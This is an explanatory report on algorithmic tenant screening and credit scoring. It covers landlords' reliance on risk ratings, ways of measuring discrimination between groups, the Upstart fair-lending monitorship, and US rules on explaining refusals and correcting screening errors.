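The most convincing solution is to accept some low scorers at random and record how many fall into arrears. If the landlord in the example accepted 40 of the 200, it should expect about six arrears cases if the score works and about one if it doesn't. That difference would usually be enough to show whether the score is useful, but not how accurate it is. Few landlords will volunteer to do this. A cheaper option is to score old applications from before the landlord used the product, but it will have rejected some of those applicants too, by other means.

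### An experiment with 209 landlords

A score's effect depends on how landlords read it, however good the score is. The best direct evidence comes from Wonyoung So's experiment, which concerned criminal and eviction records rather than online data.

First, So collected 25 sample reports from 20 US screening companies. Most listed an applicant's records without assessing them, and only four services displayed a score of their own. He then wrote simulated reports and recruited 209 people who said they were landlords through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant judged 25 reports, which gave 5,225 decisions. They could accept the applicant, refuse, or accept with an extra deposit of up to three months' rent. The simulated reports left out names, and all gave the applicant a "fair" credit score.

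Different landlords saw different formats. One group learned only that a record existed. Another saw a risk rating of low, mid or high and had to click on a link to read the details. The remaining landlords saw the details and no rating. An eviction case that was only filed, or that ended in dismissal or settlement, counted as mid risk, and an eviction order counted as high. So's published coefficients imply these acceptance rates, including acceptances with a deposit:

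| Record in the report | Existence of record only | Risk rating, details behind a link | Details, no rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| Eviction case filed, dismissed or settled | 74% | 65% | 74% |
| Eviction order | 73% | 42% | 68% |
| Misdemeanour, or criminal case without a conviction | 72% | 57% | 67% |
| Felony conviction or sex offender registration | 75% | 38% | 55% |

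Landlords who could read the details of an eviction case made little use of them. They accepted 74% of applicants whose case had ended without an eviction order, or had only just begun, and 68% of those with an order, a difference that could be due to chance. In their written explanations, about half of the landlords who described their approach said they applied a blanket rule to eviction records. Only one wrote that they knew cases could end differently but still refused everyone with an eviction record. Landlords read criminal records more carefully, and 60% said they considered details such as the type of charge or its date.

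The ratings had a much larger effect. Compared with showing landlords only that a record existed, showing a "mid" rating cut the odds of acceptance by a further 65%, and a "high" rating by a further 86%. Landlords who accepted with a deposit also asked for a larger one, by about 0.35 months' rent after a "mid" rating and 0.40 months' rent after a "high" one. Housing vouchers, a US public subsidy that pays part of a low-income tenant's rent directly to the landlord, do not cover deposits, so a larger deposit could amount to a refusal for a tenant with a voucher.

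So calls this automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated judgement even when better information is available. The landlords clearly gave weight to the rating, but they never saw a wrong one in the experiment. Every "high" rating accompanied an eviction order or a serious criminal record. The rating even helped landlords distinguish an eviction filing from an eviction order, a difference that those given only the details mostly missed. To find out whether landlords would follow a wrong rating, a researcher would have to attach a high rating to a harmless record.

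The participants also had no money at stake, and 87% managed fewer than ten homes. Because large landlords need quick, standard decisions, So expects them to rely on scores even more, which is plausible but untested here. Landlords might have less chance to correct a score built on online data, because few could say what a phone model or a late-night application ought to mean.

### How landlords and agents describe their decisions

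Interviews reveal some of the reasons, though people may describe their decisions as more careful or lawful than they are. Eva Rosen, Philip Garboden and Jennifer Cossyleon interviewed and observed 157 landlords and property managers in Baltimore, Cleveland, Dallas and Washington, DC. The American Sociological Association's *Study Explores the Role of Landlords in Housing Discrimination* reports that large landlords tended to use algorithms and small ones relied on gut feeling. Small landlords' methods included visiting applicants' current homes and checking whether their children were clean.

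Landlords can't know in advance how an applicant will behave, and US law forbids them to choose tenants by race. According to So, Rosen and her colleagues treat credit scores, eviction records and criminal records as "algorithmic proxies" for the good tenant landlords want. These scores and records can also serve as proxies for race. The researchers found that some landlords let software decide partly so that they could deny breaking fair housing law.

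Rosen and Garboden reported in Local Housing Solutions' *How Do Landlords' Screening Processes Discriminate Against Tenants?* (2024) that some landlords in the study found credit scores useless. The study covered lower-cost markets, where low scores may be too common to separate one applicant from another. *Racial Stereotypes Pervade Tenant Screening Processes* (2021), a summary by the US housing coalition NLIHC, adds that renters often had to present themselves as exceptions to a racial stereotype to pass as good tenants.

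Anna Reosti found a similar wish for deniability in Seattle. *We Go Totally Subjective* (2020) draws on her 46 interviews with industry representatives, independent landlords and managers, and renters with criminal, eviction or poor credit histories. She concluded that a housing shortage gives landlords more power and undermines laws meant to limit screening. In earlier work that So describes, Reosti found that landlords wanted as much discretion as possible but also wanted screening companies to save them the time and work of deciding. A landlord who uses a company's score can say that prejudice played no part. Reosti's evidence concerns background checks, but a score built on online behaviour would give landlords the same excuse and be harder for applicants to question.

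British agents and referencing firms sounded more cautious. *Automation hesitancy* (Beer, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) draws on 50 interviews with landlords, letting agents, tenants, referencing companies and others in UK private renting. Its evidence is closer to online data, because many of the tools it covers check applicants' bank transactions. Most interviewees wanted a person involved, often because they thought only a person would notice an unusual transaction or understand an unusual life. Someone from a property platform described both human and automated assessments as "only ever a recommendation".

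The amount of human work varied widely. At one referencing firm, staff reviewed every report, even for obviously strong applicants, though this might take only a minute or two. Another described its process as more than 95% "tech-driven". Most applicants passed, some failed instantly, and staff quickly reviewed borderline cases. A third interviewee described a service that looked automated to tenants but employed 50 people in a room. An applicant therefore can't tell from the website whether anyone read their file.

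Some of these interviewees had an interest in defending human judgement, since they or their members sell it. Others were eager for more automation. One letting agent said it would be good to have a tool they could simply trust to decide whom to rent to, although they would still want to meet the applicant. Distrust of automation may therefore be a weak safeguard that fades as the tools improve or become familiar.

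### Does the landlord decide?

Landlords usually make the formal decision, so screening companies can say that they only advise. But the CFPB says that many landlords and property managers base their decisions on proprietary risk scores, and Wu and colleagues found that some receive nothing else. A landlord who sees only "reject" has no facts with which to challenge it. Mary Louis, a Massachusetts renter who later sued SafeRent, had even less chance of contesting her screening result, because the management company told her that it could not override it.

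Landlords sometimes make the real decision before they consider any particular applicant. Consumer Finance Monitor notes that some screening companies let landlords choose the criteria that matter most to them, such as income or criminal history, and base a recommendation on those. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, describes research by Barbara Kiviat, Sara Sternberg Greene and Hesu Yoon that found discretion in tenant screening moving "upstream". People decide in advance which types of applicant deserve an exception, instead of making one for an individual whose circumstances have changed. Duke Law (2025) reports that the same researchers conducted 88 interviews with landlords, managers, and executives of rental and screening companies. Large and small landlords shared moral ideas about which records show irresponsibility, and those ideas can shape the settings of a screening product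 as easily as a conversation at a viewing.

An auditor can test the claim by checking how often a landlord departs from the recommendation. A landlord who received 200 "reject" recommendations and accepted none of those applicants may have agreed with all of them, but would need some evidence of having considered each applicant. The auditor should also ask who set the cut-off and when, because a default that nobody at the landlord's office has changed is in effect the vendor's decision.

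### The case for a uniform score

The best argument for scores is that landlords' own judgement can be much worse. A landlord who inspects children's clothes or goes by gut feeling can easily apply one standard to a white family and another to a Black one, whereas a score treats applicants with identical data the same way. Taking the reports away might not help, because a landlord who knows less about an applicant may guess more from a name or an accent.

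The *Response to Tenant Screening RFI* (2023) from CDIA, the trade association of the US credit reporting industry, makes a version of this argument, contrasting housing providers that follow set policies and "objective" reports with others, often smaller, that prefer subjective interviews or rules of thumb. CDIA represents companies that sell such reports, but the contrast is broadly consistent with what Rosen and her colleagues found.

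Scoring every applicant the same way cannot prevent discrimination at every stage. J-PAL's *Quantifying Racial Discrimination in Major US Housing Markets* describes a study of whether property managers' bias affects how they answer enquiries, which happens before anyone orders a report. A landlord can also discriminate after seeing the score, by excusing a poor result for an applicant they like. Reosti's 2018 dissertation, *Tenant Screening and Fair Housing in the Information Age*, warned that background checks may create new openings for subtle discrimination. A formula that treats everyone's data the same way can still disadvantage a protected group if the data are unfair.

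The argument from uniformity is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the landlord decides. A score curbs a landlord's prejudice only when the landlord follows it. If the landlord always follows it, the vendor and whoever set the cut-off have made the decision. If the landlord can depart from it, personal bias can return through the exceptions. A vendor that relies on both defences should have to say which one describes its product.

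Landlords could keep some of the benefits of each by publishing the cut-off, having a person review everyone just below it, and recording a reason for every exception, including those in an applicant's favour. Reviewers would need to see the underlying facts before the score, since the landlords in So's study reacted so strongly to a rating. The records would let an auditor check whether the exceptions went mostly to one group.

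## Measuring whether a score disadvantages a protected group

An auditor can measure whether a score applied uniformly leads to reliable people from one protected group being rejected more often than reliable people from another. The common measures often give conflicting results, so it matters which one a vendor quotes. Most of the evidence comes from lending, and little of it concerns online behaviour.

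### How group differences get into a score

Online traces often act as proxies. At the German furniture shop, Android users defaulted more often than iOS users. According to *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Berg and colleagues found that this difference was as large as that between a median credit score and one at the 80th percentile. If members of one ethnic group are more likely to own Android phones, perhaps because they earn less, a score that uses the operating system will rate that group lower on average, even among members who never miss a payment.

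*A Home for Digital Equity* (Humber, 2023), a law review article on tenant screening, argues that an algorithm can infer a shopper's race from purchases in a postcode where most residents are Black or Hispanic.

Past discrimination can also affect the outcome a model learns to predict. Humber cites a 2020 national study in which Black people made up almost 20% of US adult renters but nearly 33% of those facing eviction filings. Part of that gap may come from missed rent and part from landlords' choices about whom to take to court, and a model trained on filings cannot separate the two. It would treat whatever these tenants have in common online as a sign of risk, even if its only inputs were device and session traces.

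There is also less data on some groups. Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, note that past exclusion has left people of colour underrepresented in US financial and homeownership data. When a model has little data on someone, its estimate stays close to the average for people with similar records, so a reliable applicant gets about the same score as a less reliable one.

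Other content reveals a protected trait directly. Tenant Assured's reports, for example, could show that an applicant was pregnant or had recently immigrated. A landlord who reads this can act on it regardless of the score.

### Why deleting race or sex is not enough

Several weak clues together can identify a person's group almost as well as a direct question. Suppose applicants are split equally between Groups A and B, and 60% of Group B but 30% of Group A use an Android phone. An Android user then has a 67% chance of belonging to Group B. Suppose also that the same percentages apply to free email addresses and late-night applications, and that the three clues are unrelated within each group. Someone with all three then has an 89% chance of belonging to Group B, which makes them eight times as likely to belong to Group B as to Group A.

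This can matter even if the model does not infer anyone's group. The model gives weight to any combination of traces that is associated with missed payments, and if Group B misses more payments, some of those combinations will occur mostly among its members. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2024) gives the example of income, sector and employment history, which together may reveal an applicant's sex.

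A trace can differ between groups and still help predict payment. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), by the US law firm that monitored Upstart, uses the term "close proxy" only for a variable that predicts default solely or largely because of its link to a protected characteristic. An auditor can test for this by checking whether the trace still separates payers from non-payers among women alone and among men alone. If it does, it is more than a proxy for sex, although it may still widen the gap between the two groups.

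Relman Colfax found no close proxies for race, national origin, sex or age among Upstart's individual variables. Some could be used to identify borrowers aged 62 or over, but this did not seem to be the main reason they predicted default. Lenders often limit such effects by capping a variable, for example treating forty years of credit history the same as ten. The firm could not test the combinations of variables that a machine learning model creates internally, where several weak clues to a protected trait would add up.

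Removing a protected trait from a model can harm the group this was meant to protect. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a US online lender, found that the lender's model overestimated risk for women and underestimated it for Black borrowers. Adding sex and race to the model would correct both errors, but US fair lending law forbids it.

### Three measures of a gap

The approval ratio compares how often each group succeeds:

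approval ratio = share of Group B approved / share of Group A approved

A ratio of 1 means equal approval rates. Since 1978, US employment regulators have generally treated a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. Relman Colfax applied a stricter limit of 0.90 to Upstart. The ratio does not reflect which applicants would have paid.

The false refusal rate looks only at people who would have paid, and an auditor calculates it separately for each group:

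false refusal rate = refused applicants who would have paid / all applicants who would have paid

Calibration asks whether a score means the same thing for both groups. For every score s:

P(default | score s, Group A) = P(default | score s, Group B)

The vertical line means "given". If 5% of Group A's members with a score of 620 default, 5% of Group B's members with that score should default too.

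An auditor can calculate the approval ratio from the company's decisions, but the false refusal rate also requires knowing how refused applicants would have behaved. An auditor can normally check calibration only among people the company accepted. All three measures require knowing each applicant's group. Relman Colfax had to estimate group membership for Upstart's applicants, and left out American Indian, Alaskan Native and multiracial applicants because those estimates were too unreliable.

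### One cut-off, two groups

The landlord in the earlier cut-off example had 1,000 applicants, 50 of whom would fall seriously behind with the rent. These 1,000 applicants are Group A. Another 1,000 applicants, Group B, have lower and less secure incomes, and 100 of them would fall seriously behind. The landlord uses the same score and cut-off for both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
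| Would fall behind | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Refused | 200 | 600 |
| Refused applicants who would have fallen behind | 30 of 200 (15%) | 90 of 600 (15%) |
| Accepted applicants who fall behind | 20 of 800 (2.5%) | 10 of 400 (2.5%) |
| Approval rate | 80% | 40% |
| False refusal rate | 170 of 950 (17.9%) | 510 of 900 (56.7%) |

The vendor can truthfully call this score calibrated, because a refusal or an acceptance implies the same risk in both groups. But the landlord still turns away more than half of Group B's reliable members, and the approval ratio is 0.50, far below either limit.

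The conflict follows from the arithmetic. Let d be the share of a group that would fall behind. If 15% of refused applicants and 2.5% of accepted ones must fall behind in every group, d fixes the share that the landlord refuses:

share refused = (d − 0.025) / (0.15 − 0.025)

This gives 20% for Group A and 60% for Group B. Group B has twice the underlying risk but three times the refusals, and most of the extra refusals are of people who would have paid. The conflict disappears if both groups have the same risk. A perfect score would also remove most of it, because nobody who would have paid would be refused, although approval rates would still be 95% and 90%. Hurlin and colleagues cite two proofs from 2017 that some definitions of fairness are mathematically incompatible.

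The landlord could equalise approval rates by accepting 400 of the 600 people it refused from Group B. If it chose them at random, it would gain 340 reliable tenants and 60 who fall behind. Group B's false refusal rate would drop to 18.9%, close to Group A's, but 8.8% of the group's accepted members would fall behind, against 2.5% in Group A. The landlord would also be treating people with identical scores differently because of their group, which US law generally forbids.

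Calibration alone is a weak defence, because even a very crude score can be calibrated. If a vendor gave every applicant their group's average risk, say 5% for Group A and 10% for Group B, the score would be calibrated. A landlord who refused anyone above 8% would then accept all of Group A and none of Group B. Hurlin and colleagues also say that calibration is not a strict test of fairness, since most machine learning models are already designed to achieve it.

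The 10% figure also needs checking. If it comes from eviction filings, and landlords file more readily against Group B, the group's real risk may be lower than 10% and the score may not be calibrated.

### Ruling out chance

Real gaps are usually smaller than this one, and some are accidents of the sample. Hurlin and colleagues use a version of the chi-squared test, which compares the observed numbers with those one would expect if both groups faced the same refusal rate:

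χ² = sum of (observed − expected)² / expected

In the example, the landlord refuses 40% of all applicants, so the expected counts are 400 refusals and 600 acceptances in each group. The sum over these four numbers is 333. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so it is not a plausible explanation. If the landlord had just ten applicants from each group and refused two from one and six from the other, the rates would be the same but the sum would be only 3.3. A small landlord's records can therefore contain a severe gap in refusal rates that the test does not confirm, so an auditor would do better to ask the vendor for results from all its clients.

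The same test works for the other measures. An auditor compares false refusal rates by applying the test only to people who paid, and checks calibration by comparing the groups' default rates within each score band.

Hurlin and colleagues tried this on an old set of 1,000 German consumer loans, 310 of them to women. The data included savings, credit history and the purpose of the loan, but nothing about online behaviour. About 35% of the women and 28% of the men had defaulted. The researchers fitted six types of model. Most failed most of the fairness tests when sex was an input. When the researchers removed sex, most models passed, but the approval rates from a neural network, a highly flexible type of model, still differed detectably between men and women.

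Small technical choices mattered as well. One decision tree, a model that sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions, passed the tests when it did not use sex as an input. A second tree, built in the same way but with a different range of permitted settings, failed nearly all of them. An auditor therefore has to test the exact version in use and retest it after each update.

Passing the test is weak evidence of fairness when the sample includes just 310 women, because it could easily miss a moderate gap. The researchers also fitted and tested these models on the same loans, though they used separate samples in a second, larger dataset.

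### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Many models can predict about equally well while treating groups differently. A company that finds a gap can therefore look for a less discriminatory alternative, usually in five steps:

1. Measure the current model's accuracy and its gaps between groups.
2. Decide how much accuracy an alternative may lose.
3. Build alternatives by changing the type of model, its inputs or its settings.
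4. Discard those that lose too much accuracy or create a serious gap for another group.
5. Adopt the remaining model with the smallest gap, and repeat the search at the next update.

The easiest version compares a few standard types of model. Samad and colleagues, most of whom work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, a US civil rights group, did this with US mortgage applications from 2021. They compared five types, each with and without race as an input. They simulated a lender with $1 billion that approved applicants in order, starting with the best predictions, until the money ran out. They then compared the expected value of its loans with the share of Black applicants it denied.

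A random forest, which combines many decision trees, was the most accurate type of model, with a median accuracy of just over 67%. Without race as an input, it also produced the highest loan value, but it denied more Black applicants than other models did. Naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each input as separate evidence, denied the fewest Black applicants when it included race. Models that used race generally produced higher loan values and often denied fewer Black applicants, though a US lender could not normally use them. On one common error measure, the gap between white and Black applicants ranged from 5 percentage points for the fairest type of model to 24 for the random forest.

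These results show that the choice of model matters, but not that any of the alternatives predicts repayment well. The data recorded whether lenders denied an application, not whether borrowers defaulted, so Samad and colleagues assumed that every denied applicant would have defaulted. Under that assumption every past refusal was correct, and a model would count as less accurate if it approved applicants whom a lender had refused out of prejudice. The paper's values for one combined error measure also don't match its formula.

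Hurlin and colleagues instead repaired the decision tree that had failed, without rebuilding it. They gave every applicant the same value for one input at a time and found that six inputs caused the gap between men and women. The best repair was to treat everyone as having no telephone registered, which removed the detectable gap and lowered the AUC only from 83.9% to 83.3%.

The telephone variable was only weakly linked to sex and to default, so a reviewer looking for obvious proxies would probably have missed it. Deleting an input and refitting the model worked less well. Deleting the status of the applicant's bank account, for example, lowered the AUC to 67.3%. When the researchers deleted credit history instead, the gap in approval rates remained, probably because the refitted model used other inputs with similar information.

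### What the monitor found at Upstart

The most detailed public examination of a lending model in actual use was at Upstart, which uses machine learning to assess personal loans for banks and investors. The model's inputs include applicants' education, so the case concerns alternative data but not online behaviour.

In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart charged people more if they had attended historically Black or Hispanic-serving colleges. Upstart disputed this, but reached an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let Relman Colfax examine its model. Before testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average entrance test scores. It grouped them by graduates' income instead, with an adjustment so that colleges mainly attended by one racial minority did not rank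 lower as a group.

Relman Colfax found that the ratio of Black applicants' approval rate to white applicants' was below 0.90 in early 2021 and still below it a year later. Women also had a lower approval rate than men, but the ratio stayed above 0.90. The firm said that such gaps were not unusual in credit models and did not prove a violation. Upstart told National Mortgage News that the gap for Black applicants was an industry-wide problem caused by decades of racial inequality, including in credit scores.

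Relman Colfax then tested many combinations of inputs and settings. It measured accuracy with Upstart's error score, which covers both default and early repayment. Because this score varies with the sample of loans, the firm estimated that a retest of the existing model would have about a 68% chance of producing an error within 10 points of the model's average. It treated any alternative whose average error was within that range as accurate enough.

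| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error score | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Improved | Improved further, to at least 0.90 |
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

The firm would probably have recommended Model 2, which was as good as the existing model at identifying people who would default. The profit estimates assume that the existing model's predictions are correct, although the firm's tests suggested that this model predicted too many defaults. But Upstart updated its model before the search ended, so nobody used Model 2.

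By the final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), Upstart had adopted nearly all the recommendations, including the 0.90 limit, but it rejected the 10-point tolerance. Upstart argued that its business depended on offering investors the most accurate predictions possible, and that one should measure the difference between the two models directly by testing both on the same loans.

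Upstart's method is better at detecting whether one model is less accurate, because both models are tested on the same easy and difficult cases, but it does not show whether the difference matters in practice. In one of Relman Colfax's experiments, an alternative model was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period but only 0.4 points worse on later ones. The firm treated this result cautiously because it had used a simplified model and some information from the later loans had influenced the choice of alternative.

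Whether a search for a fairer model achieves anything depends on how much loss of performance the company will accept. The existing model has usually been tuned to do well on the company's chosen measure, so a fairer one will often do slightly worse on it. Relman Colfax warned that a company that accepts no loss at all may rarely, if ever, adopt an alternative.

Other lenders will give up some performance for a fairer model. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), an interview study, found that a few companies built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest one that performed within 1% or 2% of the original. Participants complained that regulators had given no clear guidance on how to test. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) describes another practice, in which a company accepts a fairer alternative if it still outperforms an earlier version of the company's own system. That seems a reasonable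 minimum, because the company once thought the earlier version good enough to use.

### Other evidence on group gaps

A more accurate model can widen the gap between groups even without new data. In a study of US mortgages described by Hurlin and colleagues, Fuster and co-authors found that machine learning increased the difference in interest rates between white and Asian borrowers on one side and Black and Hispanic borrowers on the other. Bartlett and co-authors found that minority borrowers faced similar rate gaps at online and traditional lenders.

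Automation may also reduce discrimination. Hurlin and colleagues cite work by Butler and co-authors on people who applied for a car loan and a higher credit card limit in the same year. Butler and co-authors found strong racial discrimination in car loans, which involve personal contact, and none in the card decisions, which companies tend to automate. This supports the case for uniform scores, but is little evidence about scores built on online traces.

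The most direct test of digital footprint data is to fit models to the same borrowers with and without it. *Fair Models in Credit* (2023) does this with four models. The first uses only customer, loan and credit bureau data, the second adds bank transactions, the third adds the digital footprint instead, and the fourth adds both. The study compares the models' errors across five sensitive characteristics and repeats the calculation on 500 resamples, because the fairness measures varied considerably from one test set to another. A vendor that quotes a single fairness figure should therefore also give the figure's margin of error.

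None of these studies measures a tenancy score. Humber's eviction figures describe the records that go into many such scores. A racial gap is therefore likely, but its size depends on how much weight the score gives to evictions and where the landlord sets the cut-off.

### Inclusion or redlining

Supporters of alternative data argue that it opens credit to people whom older scores exclude. Upstart says that in 2023 its model approved 116% more Black applicants than a traditional model would have, at interest rates 34% lower. Across all applicants, it approved 101% more, at rates 38% lower. If these figures are right, Upstart's model increased approvals slightly more for Black applicants than for applicants overall, but reduced their interest rates slightly less. The figures depend on the traditional model Upstart chose for comparison.

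Humber argues the opposite. In the 1930s, a US federal agency drew red lines around neighbourhoods, mostly communities of colour, that it considered too risky for mortgages. This redlining, along with later exclusion, left many Black and Hispanic families with less wealth, weaker credit records and more evictions. Scores based on those records cause these families to be refused more often and keep them out of better neighbourhoods, which Humber calls "algorithmic redlining". The result is also harder to challenge because the software appears neutral.

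Her argument is strongest for the older records, which make up most of her evidence. She accepts that automated screening worsens a problem that already existed. A landlord who read the same eviction record without a score might also refuse the applicant, so biased inputs alone do not show that scoring makes matters worse.

Online data could in principle reduce the bias. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) gives an example, with invented numbers, in which a digital footprint model predicts repayment as accurately as a model based on credit score, income and age, but reveals less about protected traits. The footprint model would be the less discriminatory alternative in that case. However, a real footprint might reveal more about race than a credit score does.

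The two sides often make different comparisons. Upstart compares one group's results under two scores, while Humber compares two groups' results under the same system. Suppose an old score approves 30% of Group A and 15% of Group B, and a new one approves 60% and 35%. Group B's approval rate more than doubles, and its ratio to Group A's rises from 0.50 to 0.58. But the gap between the two rates also grows, from 15 to 25 percentage points, and the ratio is still far below 0.80.

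To settle the dispute, a researcher would need to run the old and new scores on the same applicants and compare approvals and prices by group. The CFPB described such a test, in which a lender compared its model with a traditional one that used no alternative data or machine learning. The researcher would also need to know who later paid, including some low scorers whom the lender had accepted at random. Without data on those low scorers, nobody can tell whether the new score reduces false refusals or just approves more people. Testing Humber's claim about segregation would also require addresses, to see whether refusals keep people out of particular neighbourhoods.

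Even if a score clearly widens access to loans, it might not widen access to rental housing. If it helps an applicant with a thin credit file get a flat, another applicant has to keep looking, and only comparing outcomes by group would show who tends to lose out.

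## Explaining a refusal and correcting errors

A refused applicant needs to know which data counted against them, whether it is correct, and what would have changed the result. Comparisons between groups do not show this. US law lets renters check the data but does not require landlords to give a reason for a refusal. It does require lenders to give reasons, and EU law sometimes requires an explanation of the score itself.

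### What a refused renter can demand in the United States

The main US law is the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which covers both credit reports and tenant screening reports. A landlord who refuses someone wholly or partly because of such a report must give them an adverse action notice. The same applies if the landlord asks for a larger deposit or a guarantor because of the report. The notice can be written, electronic or spoken, and must include:

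- the name, address and telephone number of the company that supplied the report
- a statement that this company did not make the decision and cannot explain it
- the right to a free copy of the report, if the applicant asks within 60 days
- the right to dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete
- any credit score the landlord used, with its range and the main factors that lowered it.

The landlord does not have to include the report, the cut-off or the reason for the refusal. An applicant could also see every record behind a refusal but not the tenancy score that caused it. The duty to disclose scores covers only those that lenders use to predict credit behaviour, and the Act lets a screening company leave risk scores out of the applicant's copy of the file.

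Upturn (2023) cites a CFPB finding that many tenants never receive the notice, and that those who do are often still confused about why the landlord rejected them. Most courts have held that applicants cannot sue a landlord for failing to send the notice, so enforcement depends on regulators.

An invented case shows how long a correction can take.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 June | The landlord refuses the applicant and names the screening company. The applicant requests the report. |
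| 8 June | The report arrives and includes another person's eviction case. The applicant disputes it the same day. |
| 8 July | The company's 30 days to investigate run out. |
| 23 July | The extended deadline runs out, if the applicant sent more relevant information during the first 30 days. |
| 30 July | The company must have sent the result, five business days after finishing. |

The screening company must delete anything it cannot verify, but by then the landlord has probably let the flat. Some state and local laws let applicants dispute errors or explain a bad record, but according to Upturn these laws usually don't make the landlord hold the home in the meantime. An adviser should therefore send proof of the mistake, such as the court's own record, to the landlord as well as the screening company.

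Disputing the error can still protect the next application. The applicant can ask the company to send the correction to anyone who received the report in the past six months. But a different screening company may hold the same wrong record, and The Markup's *An Algorithm Can Deny You Housing* (2020) points out that there are too many companies for anyone to check all their reports in advance.

### When the Act covers online data

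The Fair Credit Reporting Act has no exception for social media or device data. It applies to a "consumer reporting agency", broadly a company that regularly collects or evaluates information about people and sells it to others for decisions about credit, housing, jobs or insurance. The information can concern someone's character, reputation or way of life as well as their debts. Whether the Act applies depends on how the company expects its customers to use the information, regardless of its source.

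The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, applied this definition to the people-search company Spokeo in 2012. Spokeo built profiles partly from social networks and marketed them to recruiters. Despite Spokeo's disclaimer that it was not a consumer reporting agency, the FTC alleged that it was one, and the company paid $800,000 to settle. That case concerned hiring, but the same reasoning would almost certainly cover a company that sold Tenant Assured's reports to US landlords.

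Applicants have fewer rights when the lender or landlord has not bought a report about them. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that, with rental histories, a refused borrower's rights depend on how the lender obtained the record. The same is true of online data.

| How the decision-maker got the data | Is it a consumer report? | What a refused applicant can use |
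|---|---|---|
| A company searches the applicant's posts and sells the landlord a report | Almost certainly | Notice, copy of the file and dispute |
| The landlord searches for the applicant's name online | No | Nothing under this Act |
| A lender records device type on its own website | Usually not | The lender's duty to give reasons |
| A lender buys a score that a vendor built from device data | Probably | Both sets of rights |
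| A lender runs a vendor's software on the lender's own data | Unclear | At least the lender's duty to give reasons |

In December 2024 the CFPB proposed a rule that would have brought more data brokers under the Act. It withdrew the proposal in May 2025, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*.

### The lender's duty to give reasons

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must also explain a refusal. The CFPB's manual for examiners, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026), sets out the procedure. The lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either state the specific principal reason or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for it. An adviser should always ask, because a lender that takes the second option need not give the reason otherwise.

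The duty to give reasons for a refusal applies only to creditors, not to ordinary landlords. It is separate from the duty to disclose a credit score. As the CFPB pointed out, listing the factors that lowered someone's score does not explain why the lender refused the loan. The lender might have refused because of the applicant's income, which is not part of the score.

Regulation B, which implements the Act, does not let a lender explain a refusal by saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe" the factors the lender actually scored (quoted in CFPB, 2024). With a simple model, a lender can find those factors by comparing the applicant with someone else, but the factors it finds can depend on whom it chooses for the comparison.

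Suppose a US lender used the German furniture shop's model and refused the second shopper from the earlier example, who ordered at 1 a.m. on an Android phone. The table shows how much each trace added to her z, the sum the model converts into a risk of default.

| Trace | Compared with the model's reference categories | Compared with the first shopper |
|---|---|---|
| Android phone | 1.05 | 1.05 |
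| Hour of purchase | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Yahoo email address | 0.75 | 1.15 |
| Number in email address | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Arrival through a paid advertisement | 0 | 0.49 |
| Name missing from email address | 0 | 0.28 |

Her phone is the main reason in one column and her email provider in the other, though the model and her data are the same in both. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests comparing an applicant with the average for all applicants or for those who only just passed, but it also accepts other methods that give similar results. An auditor should ask which comparison the lender uses and whether it applies the same one to everybody.

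### Why "device type" is a poor reason

A lender might lawfully give "device type" as a reason for refusing credit. The commentary says lenders must disclose the factor they actually used, such as "age of automobile", even if applicants cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness. Lenders do not have to explain how or why the factor counted against an applicant.

In guidance that it has since withdrawn, the CFPB said that a lender who cut someone's credit because of where they shopped should identify the type of shop or goods rather than just write "purchasing history". By that standard, the second shopper's lender should write "you applied from an Android phone". Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023) accused the agency of "overt suspicion" towards AI, but the request seems modest, since a lender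 that scored the phone must know what kind it was.

Even the more specific reason does little to help the applicant. There is no mistake to correct, and applying from an iPhone next time would not make her more likely to repay. The lender may not know why Android users default more often.

The reason is more useful to someone looking for discrimination. A regulator or adviser who saw "Android phone" on hundreds of notices could ask whether the lender was using phones as a proxy for income or ethnicity. A lender therefore has some motive to give a more familiar reason, such as "insufficient credit history", but that would break the rule if the refusal was based on the phone.

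Complex models make it harder to give accurate reasons for a refusal, because the effect of an applicant's phone on the score may depend on the hour, the email provider and dozens of other inputs. In 2022 the CFPB said that lenders may not use an algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022).

### Which federal guidance survives in 2026

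That 2022 guidance is no longer in force. On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 documents, including most of its advice on screening reports and refusals. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists all the documents below except the last.

| Subject | What the guidance added | Status | Law that still applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name-only matching (2021) | Matching records by name alone is not a reasonable procedure | Withdrawn | Reasonable procedures for "maximum possible accuracy" |
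| Background screening (2024) | Companies should keep out duplicates and sealed records, and include case outcomes | Withdrawn | The same accuracy duty |
| File disclosure (2024) | Applicants should see the complete file and every source | Withdrawn | The right to a copy of the file and its sources |
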